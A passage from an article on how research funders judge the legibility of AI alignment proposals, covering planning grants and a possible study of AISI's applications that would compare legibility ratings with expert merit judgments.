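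Open Philanthropy's planning grants are a more cautious option. For some moonshots, it was willing to fund three to six months for applicants to develop the idea, consult advisers and occasionally run a small pilot. The funder risks much less money and gets a proposal it can judge better. But the first 300 words still have to be clear enough to win the planning grant.

### A study that funders could run

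None of these funders or critics cites a study linking the legibility of alignment proposals to both their chances of funding and their later results. The study of 135 alignment proposals involved no real grants or completed projects, and the federal grant records come mostly from other fields.

AISI could run a better study with its 800 applications. Generalists could rate a random sample for legibility after ten minutes' reading, and specialists could take several hours to judge the merit of the same applications. If the more legible applications reached the shortlist more often than others of equal merit, the first stage probably favoured clarity for its own sake or judged the obscure ones less accurately.

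Results from the 60 funded projects alone would be much less informative. Even a simple correlation between legibility and success would have a margin of error of about 0.25 either way, and the selection of projects would have weakened any positive link. The institute would also need to follow rejected applicants who did the work with other funding. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project* page, a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, so an experiment on new applicants will have to wait. Researchers could still study the existing applications if the institute and the applicants agreed.
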